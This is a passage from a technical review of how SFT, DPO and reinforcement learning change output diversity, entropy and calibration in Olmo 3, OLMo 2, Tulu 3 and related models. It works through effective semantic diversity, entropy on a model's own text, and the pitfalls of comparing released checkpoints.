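The RL-Zero models that improved are more informative than those that barely changed, which would naturally keep their diversity. The model trained on instruction following improved its IFEval accuracy from 45% to 60%, and the distance among its correct answers rose from 0.333 to 0.371. The longer-trained code model improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, while its total distance rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. Among correct programs, however, its distance was only 0.071, compared with an uncertain 0.123 for the base model. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model without making its answers more alike, at least on one task, but no RL-Zero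 model comes close to Think or Instruct across all tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues also argue that the type of reward predicts how much diversity remains after training. On average, the model with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of its diversity, the one with code rewards kept 88%, and the mathematics models fell in between. The 99% depends heavily on CRUXEval, where that model's distance doubled. Without this task, it kept 93%. The model trained on general tasks kept about 87%, less than the code model. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the first code model's distance fell from 0.319 to 0.178, but the version with more code training stayed at 0.314. These differences are too irregular for the type of reward alone to explain.

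### Counting only good answers

The split between errors and correct answers works only where a program can check the answer. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure that also covers creative writing. The measure, effective semantic diversity, counts answers only to the extent that they are both good and different. The models evaluated include the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Tulu 3.

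For programs, they wrote 108 tasks that describe an input but leave open what to do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input, and two programs are the same if they return the same results. Effective diversity is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

Suppose a base model and a post-trained model each make 32 attempts at a program. The base model writes 8 valid programs, of which 7 are distinct, and the post-trained model writes 24, of which 12 are distinct. Effective diversity rises from 0.22 to 0.38, but the share of valid programs that are distinct falls from 88% to 50%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because effective diversity is calculated over all attempts, including invalid ones. A user who wants many working ideas would do better with the post-trained model, even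 though its probabilities are more concentrated.

Shypula and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning produced more effective diversity than SFT models because more of their programs worked. DPO alone had no statistically significant advantage over SFT on this measure. Among valid programs, the models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning repeated themselves more than the SFT models did.

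For creative writing, they used 100 story prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1. The score for a pair of stories is

quality(A) × quality(B) × (1 − similarity)

The results for the Tulu 3 checkpoints with a plain instruction and no examples, multiplied by 100, were:

| Stage | Quality, 8B | Difference only, 8B | Effective diversity, 8B | Quality, 70B | Difference only, 70B | Effective diversity, 70B |
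|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| RLVR | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |

Without accounting for quality, DPO causes by far the largest loss of diversity, removing about half of what remained after SFT. When quality is included, SFT doubles effective diversity at 8B, and the later stages change it little. At 70B, the final model has lower effective diversity than the base model.

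Because the formula multiplies the quality of both stories, doubling quality quadruples effective diversity. The rise in quality from the 8B base model to the final checkpoint would have increased effective diversity about eightfold if the stories had stayed as different from each other. The measured increase was less than twofold because the stories became much more alike.

Shypula and colleagues conclude that models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning also have higher effective diversity than SFT models in creative writing. The scores they list for each model don't support this. Across the 12 pairs of SFT and DPO models, which cover four base models and three prompt formats, DPO scores 0.02 points higher on average. Reinforcement learning scores lower than SFT in five of nine pairs and 0.65 points lower on average. Yet in their summary of the same experiment, they report large and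 statistically significant gains for both methods. Unless the listed scores are wrong, they better support the conclusion that SFT raises effective diversity in stories and the later stages leave it roughly unchanged.

### Story continuations along the 32B Instruct line

A base model is a convenient baseline for measuring lost diversity, but a good predictor should match the diversity of human text rather than maximize it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models with human writers in *Narrative Flattening*. They took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker* and 330 from two other collections, cut each one at four points, and had models write the rest. The models were the Olmo 3 32B base model and the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of the Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct line. Each model wrote five continuations per opening at a temperature of 1.2.

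The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*. The unevenness of topic shifts measures how much the distance between neighbouring sentences varies. It is high when a story stays with one subject for a while and then jumps to another, and low when it moves in steps of equal size. The measures of style use embeddings trained to ignore content.

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
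| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences with surprise, curiosity or conflict | 41.0% | 79.2% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Style variance within one opening (base = 1) | – | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The base model scores far above the human writers on two of these measures, which cover variation and use of emotion, perhaps partly because of the high temperature. The SFT checkpoint comes closest to the human writers on both, and the DPO checkpoint falls well below them. A drop from the base model's level can therefore bring the text closer to human writing. But a measure of the distance between the model's overall style and the human writers' rose from 0.25 for the base model to 0.41 after SFT and 0.53 after DPO.

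Li and colleagues also tested how much of the change from base to SFT comes from the prompt. The base model normally received only the opening of the story, while the other checkpoints received an instruction to continue it. When they added a similar instruction to the base model's prompt, its style variance across *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level. The SFT checkpoint was at 0.52, so the prompt accounts for most of the apparent effect of SFT. On the other two collections, the instruction made almost no difference. It also had little effect on the unevenness of topic shifts, which rose from 0.093 to 0.100.

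The step from SFT to DPO doesn't have this problem, because both checkpoints received the same prompt and wrote continuations of fairly similar length. At that step, the variance among five continuations of one opening fell from 0.83 to 0.37 of the base level, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.43. Almost all of the narrowing had happened by the end of DPO, although Li and colleagues describe it as progressive across the stages.

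In the 7B Instruct line, Karouzos and colleagues found the opposite order on story prompts: the two rounds of SFT removed 49% of base diversity and DPO removed 9%. The order also reversed in OLMo 2, where SFT reduced the branching factor more than DPO did at 7B but less at 13B. Model size could explain the reversal in both families, but the two Olmo 3 studies also differ in temperature, prompts and what they measure. Karouzos and colleagues used embeddings that mainly capture content, while Li and colleagues used embeddings of style. SFT may narrow what a model writes about, and DPO may narrow how it writes. Applying both measures to the same stories would test this.

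## Entropy on a model's own text across the Olmo 3 32B checkpoints

The branching factors for OLMo 2 come from stories that each checkpoint wrote itself. A checkpoint's entropy may be quite different on text from another source. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared entropy on the two kinds of text at every post-training stage of Olmo 3 32B. They found no gap in the base model, but the final checkpoint had lower entropy on its own text. They take this as a sign that a post-trained model no longer just predicts text. To judge that claim, we need to know how entropy behaves in a model that does only predict text.

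### Entropy and surprise in a pure predictor

The surprise of a token is its log loss, −log p, and entropy is the average surprise of tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. On text from its training distribution, a pure predictor's mean entropy should equal its mean surprise. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, the forecast of 0.9 has a mean surprise of 0.765 nats but an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the forecaster is overconfident.

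The model does not have to be perfect for the two to match. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that they are equal whenever training has reached a point where small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss. A language model computes a score z(v) for every token v and converts the scores to probabilities, p(v) = exp(z(v))/Z. The surprise of the actual token is log Z − z(actual), and the entropy is log Z − Σ p(v) z(v). Subtracting one from the other gives

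surprise − entropy = Σ p(v) z(v) − z(actual)

Multiplying all the scores by 1 + ε sharpens the distribution if ε is positive and flattens it if ε is negative. At ε = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to ε equals the right-hand side of this equation. If surprise exceeds entropy on average, flattening all the distributions slightly would lower the loss, and if entropy exceeds surprise, sharpening them slightly would. The last layer of a language model can make either change by rescaling its weights, so training should remove the gap between average surprise and average entropy.

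An imperfect but fully trained predictor is too uncertain on average, though it can still be overconfident in particular contexts. For example, suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common contexts. Token A comes next 90% of the time in the first and 50% of the time in the second, and the model gives A a probability of 0.7 in both. Its surprisal averages 0.441 nats in the first context and 0.780 in the second. The mean is 0.611 nats, which is also the model's entropy, while the true distributions have a mean entropy of only 0.509 nats. The model is therefore too uncertain on average, even though it is overconfident in the second context.

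Zucchet and Linderman tested the equality on OLMo 2 base models from 1B to 32B and on eight models from Pythia, an older open series, from 70M to 12B. They averaged entropy and surprise over about two million tokens of each model's training data. The two matched closely at every size, even though developers usually stop pretraining before the loss has fully settled. Larger models have a lower loss, so they have lower entropy.

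SFT also minimises log loss, and the equality between entropy and loss held for the OLMo 2 SFT checkpoints on the SFT data but not on the pretraining data, where entropy had fallen. Loss on the pretraining data is unlikely to have fallen too, since SFT does not train on it, so these checkpoints are probably overconfident on web text. The proof does not extend to DPO or RLVR, which do not minimise log loss, and the test did not include checkpoints from either stage.

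### Entropy drift in long generations

The equality concerns text from the training data. When a base model generates text, its context fills with its own output and its entropy rises. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported this rise in GPT-2 and in an LSTM, an older type of network. Cao and colleagues measured it in larger models by giving each model 128 tokens of a human-written text, along with the prompt where there was one, and letting it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. They used 5,000 examples each from Wikipedia, stories and programming solutions. The surprise on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly with position, while the entropy of the generated ones rose.

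Drift in ordinary text is only slightly smaller in larger models. The gap between entropy and log loss scales roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for the two text sources and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have a gap about 11% smaller on text and 50% smaller on code.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which generation goes wrong after a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For code, α is about 1.5, so ten times as much data cuts the chance by just over half. For ordinary text, α is about 1, and more data barely helps because it keeps adding new rare tokens. The fit is good, but it is based on three datasets.

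A base model should thus have higher entropy on its own long texts than on human ones, so prediction errors that build up during generation are not expected to lower entropy on a model's own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found no entropy gap in the Olmo 3 base model, but this does not conflict with that expectation because they compared its answers with those of other models, not with human text.

The choice of text also matters for Cao and colleagues' finding that entropy falls below log loss in the largest instruction-tuned models, because they measured entropy on the model's own text and log loss on human text. Suppose an assistant has an entropy of 0.5 nats per token on its own text and a log loss of 2.5 on human text. It looks extremely overconfident, but its entropy on the human text could be 2.4 nats, close to its log loss there. One has to measure entropy on both texts to tell whether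 the gap comes from overconfidence or from the difference in text.

### The same answers in three positions

Asvin G. and Lindsey used 20 open-ended prompts, such as "What causes earthquakes?" and "How do I make a good cup of coffee?". They ran each Olmo 3 checkpoint on its own answers and other models' answers to these prompts, and recorded its entropy over the next token. They presented the answers in three ways: in the assistant's turn of the chat template, in the user's turn, and as plain text without a template.

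The base model's entropy did not differ between its own text and other text. After SFT, entropy was lower on the model's own text in the assistant turn but higher in the user turn and without a template. After DPO, entropy was lower on the model's own text in all three cases, and RLVR widened the gap.

In other families of post-trained models, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. For example, a model with an entropy of 1.05 nats per token on other text and 0.30 on its own would have branching factors of about 2.9 and 1.35.

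Surprisingly, the gap appears as early as SFT, before the model starts training on answers it has just generated, which first happens in RLVR. According to *Olmo 3*, the SFT data contain synthetic reasoning traces, and the DPO pairs include completions from Qwen 3 32B. A model therefore does not need to train on its own text for its probabilities to depend on who wrote a passage, although such training may explain why the gap grows at the end.

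Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect could reinforce itself. Post-training makes the model more confident in text formatted as an assistant's answer. When the model then generates such an answer, most tokens have low surprise, which further reduces the entropy of the next prediction. They present this only as a possibility and say they cannot fully explain how SFT and DPO produce the effect.

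### From simulating a character to acting as one

Under the simulator view, nothing should lead a base model to treat its own output differently from other text. A post-trained assistant's output becomes its next input, so its earlier choices can carry information about what it will write next. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the change at SFT and DPO as a shift from predicting a character to acting as one.

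Their best evidence that post-trained models settle on an answer in advance comes from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the base model and Meta's assistant eight vague requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. On every request, the assistant's most common topic made up a larger share of its replies than the base model's did, and the assistant covered fewer topics overall.

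They then started the reply with a few fixed words, such as "Haggis is", after either the vague request or a specific one about haggis. Over the rest of the reply, the assistant had higher entropy after the vague request, where it would usually have picked another food. The base model had lower entropy after the vague request. (One sentence in the paper reverses the assistant's result, but the figure, its caption and the abstract all agree with the version given here.) The opening words were identical, so their wording alone cannot explain the difference. But "Haggis is" is also a more surprising start after the vague request, so surprise could still explain some of the difference.

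They also looked for directions in Llama's internal activations that track entropy and surprise. Most of these directions resembled the base model's when the assistant processed web text, but not when it generated answers in the chat template. This fits the idea of a separate mode for acting as the assistant, but the two conditions differ in the kind of text, the template and who wrote the text. Testing other models' answers in the same template would isolate the effect of authorship.

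Despite the entropy gap, a model may be unable to say which texts it wrote. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below a 90% baseline when asked directly whether they had written a text, and most rarely answered yes. Asvin G. and Lindsey got better results with a narrower question. They told Llama that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its reply, and asked it to judge, after answering, whether this had happened. In five of the eight topic areas, chosen because short openings reliably triggered detection there, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99.

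To find out what this verdict depends on, they replaced the network's stored values for the vague request with those for the specific one, so that the request matched the opening. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The part of the replacement along the entropy and surprise directions had no effect on the verdict. The model's stated verdict therefore depends on something other than the surprise signal that influences its entropy, so the two need separate evidence.

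### Unsurprising input

Lower entropy on own text could also come from a habit that base models already have. After an expected token, a model tends to be more certain about the next one, and after an unexpected token, less certain. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this by taking a fixed context in which the model had entropy H, adding one token with surprise S, and recording the new entropy H′. They repeated this with tokens from twenty levels of likelihood and fitted a line:

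(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The coefficient a measures how strongly entropy responds to unexpected tokens, and β is the change in entropy after a token whose surprise equals the model's entropy. With invented values of a = 0.1 and β = 0, and an entropy of 1 nat, a token with 3 nats of surprise would raise the next entropy by 20%, and one with 0.2 nats would lower it by 8%.

The sensitivity a was about the same for Llama's base model on web text and for the assistant, both on web text and in its chat template. The mechanism therefore exists before post-training. It also appears to be causal, because shifting the assistant's activations towards high surprise raised its entropy and shifting them towards low surprise reduced it. Shifting them along a direction that tracks entropy itself changed the output entropy by at most 0.06 nats.

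This mechanism and the equality from pretraining could together produce much of the Olmo 3 result without the model recognizing its own text. When a model samples text at a temperature of 1, its mean surprise on that text equals its mean entropy by definition, so the upward and downward pushes on entropy roughly cancel. In a base model, they also cancel on other text that resembles its training data, which would explain why the base model shows no gap. Post-training breaks the equality for other text. If the model's surprise on other models' answers is now higher than its entropy on average, those answers will keep pushing its entropy up, while its own text will not.

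This account does not explain two results. Outside the assistant turn, the SFT checkpoint has higher entropy on its own text. In both Llama models, β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat template, where entropy falls even when the input is as surprising as expected. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore attribute only part of the gap to surprise.

The evidence from β is weaker than it seems because β may reflect position as well as the template. The paper describes taking the chat measurements at the end of the prompt, where the assistant starts its answer, whereas the web measurements used passages of running text. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor of post-trained models falls steeply early in an answer, so a negative β might partly reflect this fall. Repeating the measurement halfway through an answer would test this.

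### Training only on assistant turns

SFT normally computes its loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the assistant turn is where the model learned to give narrow predictions. Its own answers also resemble the training examples more than other models' answers do. Together, these may explain the SFT result in the assistant turn, in which case the effect depends on how closely a text matches the training data, not on who wrote it. Measuring entropy in the assistant turn on answers from the models that wrote the SFT examples would test this. If it is as low as on the checkpoint's own answers, authorship has no additional effect.

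DPO is harder to explain in this way, because it also trains on the assistant's answers, yet the effect then spreads to the user turn and to plain text. Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that training on preferences instead of predictive accuracy makes the effect generalise beyond the assistant's turn. This is possible, but DPO also comes after SFT and uses different data. Any further training might have spread the effect, since all three positions use the same weights. A second round of SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO pairs would help separate these explanations.

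Distillation, which trains one model to match another's probabilities, can separate the effect of the training objective from that of the text's source. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6B Qwen3 base model to imitate larger Qwen3 assistants on mathematics problems. The training text came from either the small model or the large one, and the objective was either KL(teacher‖student), as in SFT, or KL(student‖teacher), the direction of the penalty in DPO and RLVR. The first objective raised entropy and the second lowered it, whichever text they used. Switching to the small model's own text raised entropy slightly, but the objective's effect was two to three times larger. These are single runs of a different kind of training, but they suggest that RLVR could widen the gap in Olmo 3 because of its objective and not because the model trains on its own answers.

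### Differences between the checkpoints' answers

Each stage also changes the answers. If DPO makes Olmo 3's answers more formulaic, they may be easier for any model to predict, including one trained without DPO. A growing gap would then partly reflect more formulaic answers.

To separate the text from the model that processes it, one can have two checkpoints process both sets of answers. Suppose the results, in nats per token, were these invented figures:

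| Checkpoint | Entropy on base model's answers | Entropy on RLVR checkpoint's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| RLVR | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The base model's entropy is 0.4 nats lower on the RLVR checkpoint's answers, so that much of the drop comes from the text itself. The RLVR checkpoint's entropy is 0.7 nats lower on the same answers, and only the remaining 0.3 nats depend on the match between the checkpoint and the text. If the last figure in the table were 0.6, the RLVR checkpoint would still have lower entropy on its own answers, but the drop would be the same 0.4 nats as for the base model, with no additional effect from the text being its own.

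Plainer text is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap occurs in several model families. If two assistants each have lower entropy on their own answers than on the other's, the reason cannot be that one set of answers is easier for every model. This shows that the effect exists in finished assistants, but not how much of its growth from DPO to RLVR in Olmo 3 comes from changes in the answers.

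### Persona and model size

The gap is largest when the model answers as its default assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a weaker effect when a system prompt assigned another character. This supports their reading, since a model that had learned to act as one character should show the effect most strongly in that role. But post-training examples usually feature the default assistant, so the effect could also be weaker for other characters because the model was trained on them less. Training a checkpoint mostly on a different character could help distinguish these explanations. If the largest gap moved to that character, the effect would depend on the role used in training and not on anything specific to the default assistant.

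The three- to fourfold difference appears across model sizes. Comparisons between sizes should use ratios as well as differences in nats, because larger models start with lower entropy. Falls from 1.2 to 0.4 nats and from 0.6 to 0.2 nats are both threefold, but the first is twice as large in nats.

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced entropy more in larger Qwen2.5 models and also raised their log loss on human text more, but the pattern did not hold reliably in other model families. As with the stages of OLMo 2, the training recipe may matter as much as the number of parameters.

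### Choosing the text for an entropy measurement

A single entropy figure per stage can mislead because it does not show whether the model's predictions changed in general or only on its own text. Suppose that at DPO, entropy falls from 0.8 to 0.4 nats on the model's own text but stays at 2.0 nats on a fixed set of human texts. Someone who measured only the model's own text would report that DPO halved the model's entropy, while someone who measured only the human texts would report no effect.

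Evidence suggests that SFT lowers entropy generally, not only on a model's own text. In the OLMo 2 models that Zucchet and Linderman tested, entropy fell after SFT on both the pretraining data and the SFT data, neither of which the models wrote. The large fall in branching factor that Yang and colleagues found at SFT in OLMo 2 7B is therefore probably not limited to the model's own text. No one has run a comparable test on OLMo 2 after DPO, so part of the further fall at that stage could be specific to the model's own text.

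Entropy measured on a model's own text also depends on the length of its answers. Zucchet and Linderman point out that averaging over all tokens gives long answers more weight, and that averaging within each answer first can reverse the direction of a change. Using a fixed text avoids this problem. It also allows a useful comparison of entropy with surprise, which are equal on average when the model samples the text itself at a temperature of 1. On a fixed text, a drop in entropy with no drop in surprise points to growing overconfidence, while an equal drop in both suggests that the model has become better at predicting that text.

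Post-trained models tend to have higher entropy on text they did not write, so they may behave differently from how they do in their own replies when an evaluation starts a reply with prepared words or asks them to continue another model's reasoning. In agent tasks, a model's output alternates with documents, program output and other outside text. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test such mixtures, so it is unclear whether entropy rises briefly after each outside passage or stays high for the rest of the task.

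## What comparing released checkpoints cannot show

Subtracting one released checkpoint's score from the next one's gives the combined effect of everything the developers changed in between. The result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the training method, or whether a second run of the same recipe would give the same figure. The prompt, the temperature and the scoring rule can also create a difference that training did not cause. Most of these problems can be fixed, but often only with new training runs.

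### Method, data and amount of training

Both the loss and the data changed between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, so a fall in entropy could come from either change or from further training.

The amount of SFT affects entropy even when the base model and data stay the same. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on the same 5,000 programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data. The entropy of the first token, averaged over three runs, was 0.227 nats after one pass and 0.120 after 5.8. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B it fell from 0.399 to 0.185. Longer SFT roughly halved the entropy in both models, a larger relative fall than the 24% that Huang and colleagues measured at the DPO stage of Tulu 3.

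The effect of a stage can also have opposite directions on different tasks. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a German text, and whether they can judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The measure was

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT lowered d′ for the authorship of textbook summaries from −0.12 to −0.50 and raised it for negated statements from 0.80 to 3.36.

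The training data are a plausible reason. Laubrock searched the Tulu 3 SFT data, which OLMo 2 also uses, and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. A keyword search can miss requests in unexpected wording, so this is only suggestive. Separating the causes requires training copies of one model that differ in a single way, as Xie and colleagues did when they applied SFT, DPO and GRPO to the same examples.

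### The checkpoint each stage starts from

The same training can have different effects on different starting checkpoints. Aphale and Liu trained each of their SFT checkpoints with the same GRPO setup (400 steps, no KL penalty) and tested the models on 40 programming problems. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column for each model is the highest pass@10 during reinforcement learning.

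| Passes of SFT | Qwen, entropy | Qwen, pass@1 before RL | Qwen, best pass@10 | DeepSeek, entropy | DeepSeek, pass@1 before RL | DeepSeek, best pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 0.806 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 0.861 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 0.750 | 0.274 | 38.3% | 0.891 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 0.671 | – | – | – |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 0.608 | 0.285 | 41.3% | 0.881 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 0.481 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 0.888 |

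For Qwen, the SFT checkpoint with the best score before reinforcement learning gave the worst result afterwards. Its lowest first-token entropy among five test prompts also fell further, by 78% between step 10 and step 400, compared with 37% for the checkpoint with one pass of SFT. Someone with only one of these series would have attributed either a 37% or a 78% drop in entropy to the same reinforcement-learning procedure.

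Aphale and Liu explain the collapse by the way GRPO learns. If all eight answers to a prompt pass or all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from comparing them. When a single answer passes with probability p, this happens with probability

(1 − p)^8 + p^8

which is 19% at p = 0.187 and 85% at p = 0.02. Half of the groups are useless at p = 0.083. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model fell from 8.5% correct at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200, below that threshold. The DeepSeek models started far above it and didn't collapse.

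This explains why the Qwen model failed to recover, but not why its accuracy fell, since it started at 18.7%. Low entropy may not be the cause either. Aphale and Liu raised the same checkpoint's entropy with label smoothing, which trains the model to spread a little probability evenly over all tokens. The result after reinforcement learning was even worse, with a best pass@10 of 0.214 in a single run.

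The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a more precise test after training, with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 was 0.597 for the Qwen model with one pass of SFT and 0.553 for the one with 5.8 passes. That gap is in the same direction as the one in the table but much smaller. Reinforcement learning had lowered pass@10 by 0.067 in the first model and by 0.148 in the second.

A small entropy loss at the RLVR stage of OLMo 2 doesn't show that RLVR generally removes little entropy, because SFT and DPO may have left little to remove. Applying the same stage to several starting checkpoints would test this. Apertus 1.5 provides a rough version of the test because it reverses the order of the stages, but it also uses different data and a different base model.

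### Variation between training runs

More prompts and samples reduce the sampling error of a measurement, but they always test the same weights. Learning how much the result depends on chance during training requires training the model again.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent several weeks comparing datasets and recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek before they repeated one configuration with three random seeds. The seed determined only the order of the data and the adapter's starting values, yet the scores on a 1,000-question test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured, and about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. In the run that scored 68.7, 41% of the answers lacked the final line required by the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The language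 of the reasoning didn't vary at all, so some properties are far more stable than accuracy.

They also calculated how many runs per recipe would be enough to detect a difference Δ, for a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of success:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

If the standard deviation between runs is σ = 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40.

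Other experiments show less variation. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three SFT runs had accuracies between 52.0% and 52.2% and AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.635. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports 53.9% to 55.2% on GSM8K for three SFT runs of a 1.5B model, but 16.5% and 12.4% for two DPO runs of a 3B model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used three seeds for five post-training sequences on three base models. DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on variation after a later GRPO stage differed between models.

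There is little evidence on entropy itself. Across Aphale and Liu's three Qwen runs with one pass of SFT, entropy spanned a range of about 0.09 nats, almost as much as the average fall of 0.107 nats between one pass and 5.8 passes. They measured only the first token on 40 prompts, so an average over long answers may well vary less. Still, if each stage was trained only once, a difference of a few hundredths of a nat between two stages could easily be due to the seed.

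Repeating only the last training stage does not measure how much the full pipeline varies between runs. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* notes this limitation for its own repeated runs of a final stage, which all start from one checkpoint. Likewise, ten DPO runs from the released Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint would show how much results vary between DPO runs that start there. The average result might be different if the DPO runs started from another SFT run.

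The Allen Institute released midtraining runs of OLMo 2 1B with three seeds, so outsiders can check the effect of the seed at that stage without training anything. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) compared two of these runs on documents that neither had seen. The log loss differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 across documents. Random differences in data order therefore hardly affect how well these models predict ordinary text. The developers have not released comparable repeated runs for SFT, DPO or RLVR.

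### Template, wording and temperature

A stage effect can appear or disappear with the prompt format. Laubrock gave base and post-trained models the same plain prompt, and then gave the post-trained models the question again in their chat template. The table shows d′ for OLMo 2 7B on two sets of texts:

| Texts | Base, plain prompt | Final model, plain prompt | Final model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
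| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Chat messages | −0.07 | +0.28 | +0.03 |

Post-training lowers d′ on the summaries by 0.32 when the models get the same prompt. If only the final model gets a template, d′ falls by 0.04, and post-training appears to have almost no effect.

For calibration and diversity, the template usually enlarges the difference from the base model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) covers six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points with the same prompt, and the template added another 2.7, about a sixth of the total increase. The template's share was larger in the test by Huang and colleagues, perhaps because they counted high-confidence errors instead of calculating ECE.

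*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models give less diverse answers when prompted with a conversation template than when given plain text to complete. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports on fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time. With the template, most called time a river or a weaver. Without it, they also called time a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

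No prompt format is neutral. A plain prompt is familiar to the base model but unlike most of the data the post-trained model saw last, and a template has the opposite problem. The safest design is to test every checkpoint with both formats. If the difference between training stages has the same direction in both, the format is unlikely to be the cause.

The prompt wording also needs checking. Laubrock repeated 18 comparisons between base and final models with three prompts. On average, post-training lowered d′ with each prompt, but d′ fell with all three in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. Placing the question before the text changed individual effects by an average of 0.30, while the average magnitude of an effect was 0.43.

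Laubrock also tested a predictor property, the use of base rates. The prompt gave the share of texts that came from an AI as either 20% or 80%. An ideal forecaster would raise the log odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77 nats, when the share went from 20% to 80%. The six base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats, while five of the six final models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93. Post-training appeared to make most of the models go from underusing the base rate to overusing it. The wording also affected the result, since the shift in Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats when the sentence named the human share first. Post-trained models also gave more extreme log odds in general, which accounts for part of the increase.

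The relative change in entropy between two checkpoints depends on the sampling temperature, even when both are sampled at the same one. Suppose SFT changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.95 and 0.05. At a temperature of 1, entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.199 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, it falls from 0.432 to 0.019 nats. Both falls are about 0.41 nats, but the first is about two thirds of the starting entropy and the second is 96%. According to *The Price of Format* (2025), raising the temperature increases diversity less when the prompt uses a full chat template. A comparison should therefore include a temperature of 1 and preferably one other setting.

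### Answer length and discarded answers

Post-training often changes the length of answers, and many measures change with it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos reject any measure that correlates with output length. They considered counting sentences to measure how many reasoning steps a model takes, but the count was little more than the number of words divided by 12. For entropy and diversity, one can cut all answers to the same length, as Khoriaty and colleagues did, or compare checkpoints position by position.

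Removing invalid answers can distort a comparison as well. Suppose a base model answers only 20 of 100 questions in the required format and gets 18 of them right, while the SFT model answers all 100 in that format and gets 70 right. The base model's accuracy is 90% if researchers discard invalid answers, so SFT seems to lower accuracy, but 18% if they count invalid answers as wrong, so SFT seems to raise it greatly. Discarding invalid answers is unfair to the SFT model because the 20 questions may be the easy ones, and counting them as wrong treats formatting errors as a lack of knowledge. Comparing both models on only those 20 questions avoids the first problem but leaves out most of the test.

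Reading answers from the model's probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Laubrock excluded models that put less than 30% of their probability on the two permitted answer words. This mostly affected the Gemma 3 base models, which put only 18% to 32% on those words for the truth questions. A stricter threshold of 50% for the authorship questions left 9 of the 18 comparisons. The average fall in d′ hardly changed, from 0.34 to 0.31, but its confidence interval now just included zero. Reporting each checkpoint's share of valid output, and the result under more than one threshold, lets readers see how much the result depends on the filter.

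### Instruction data in the base model

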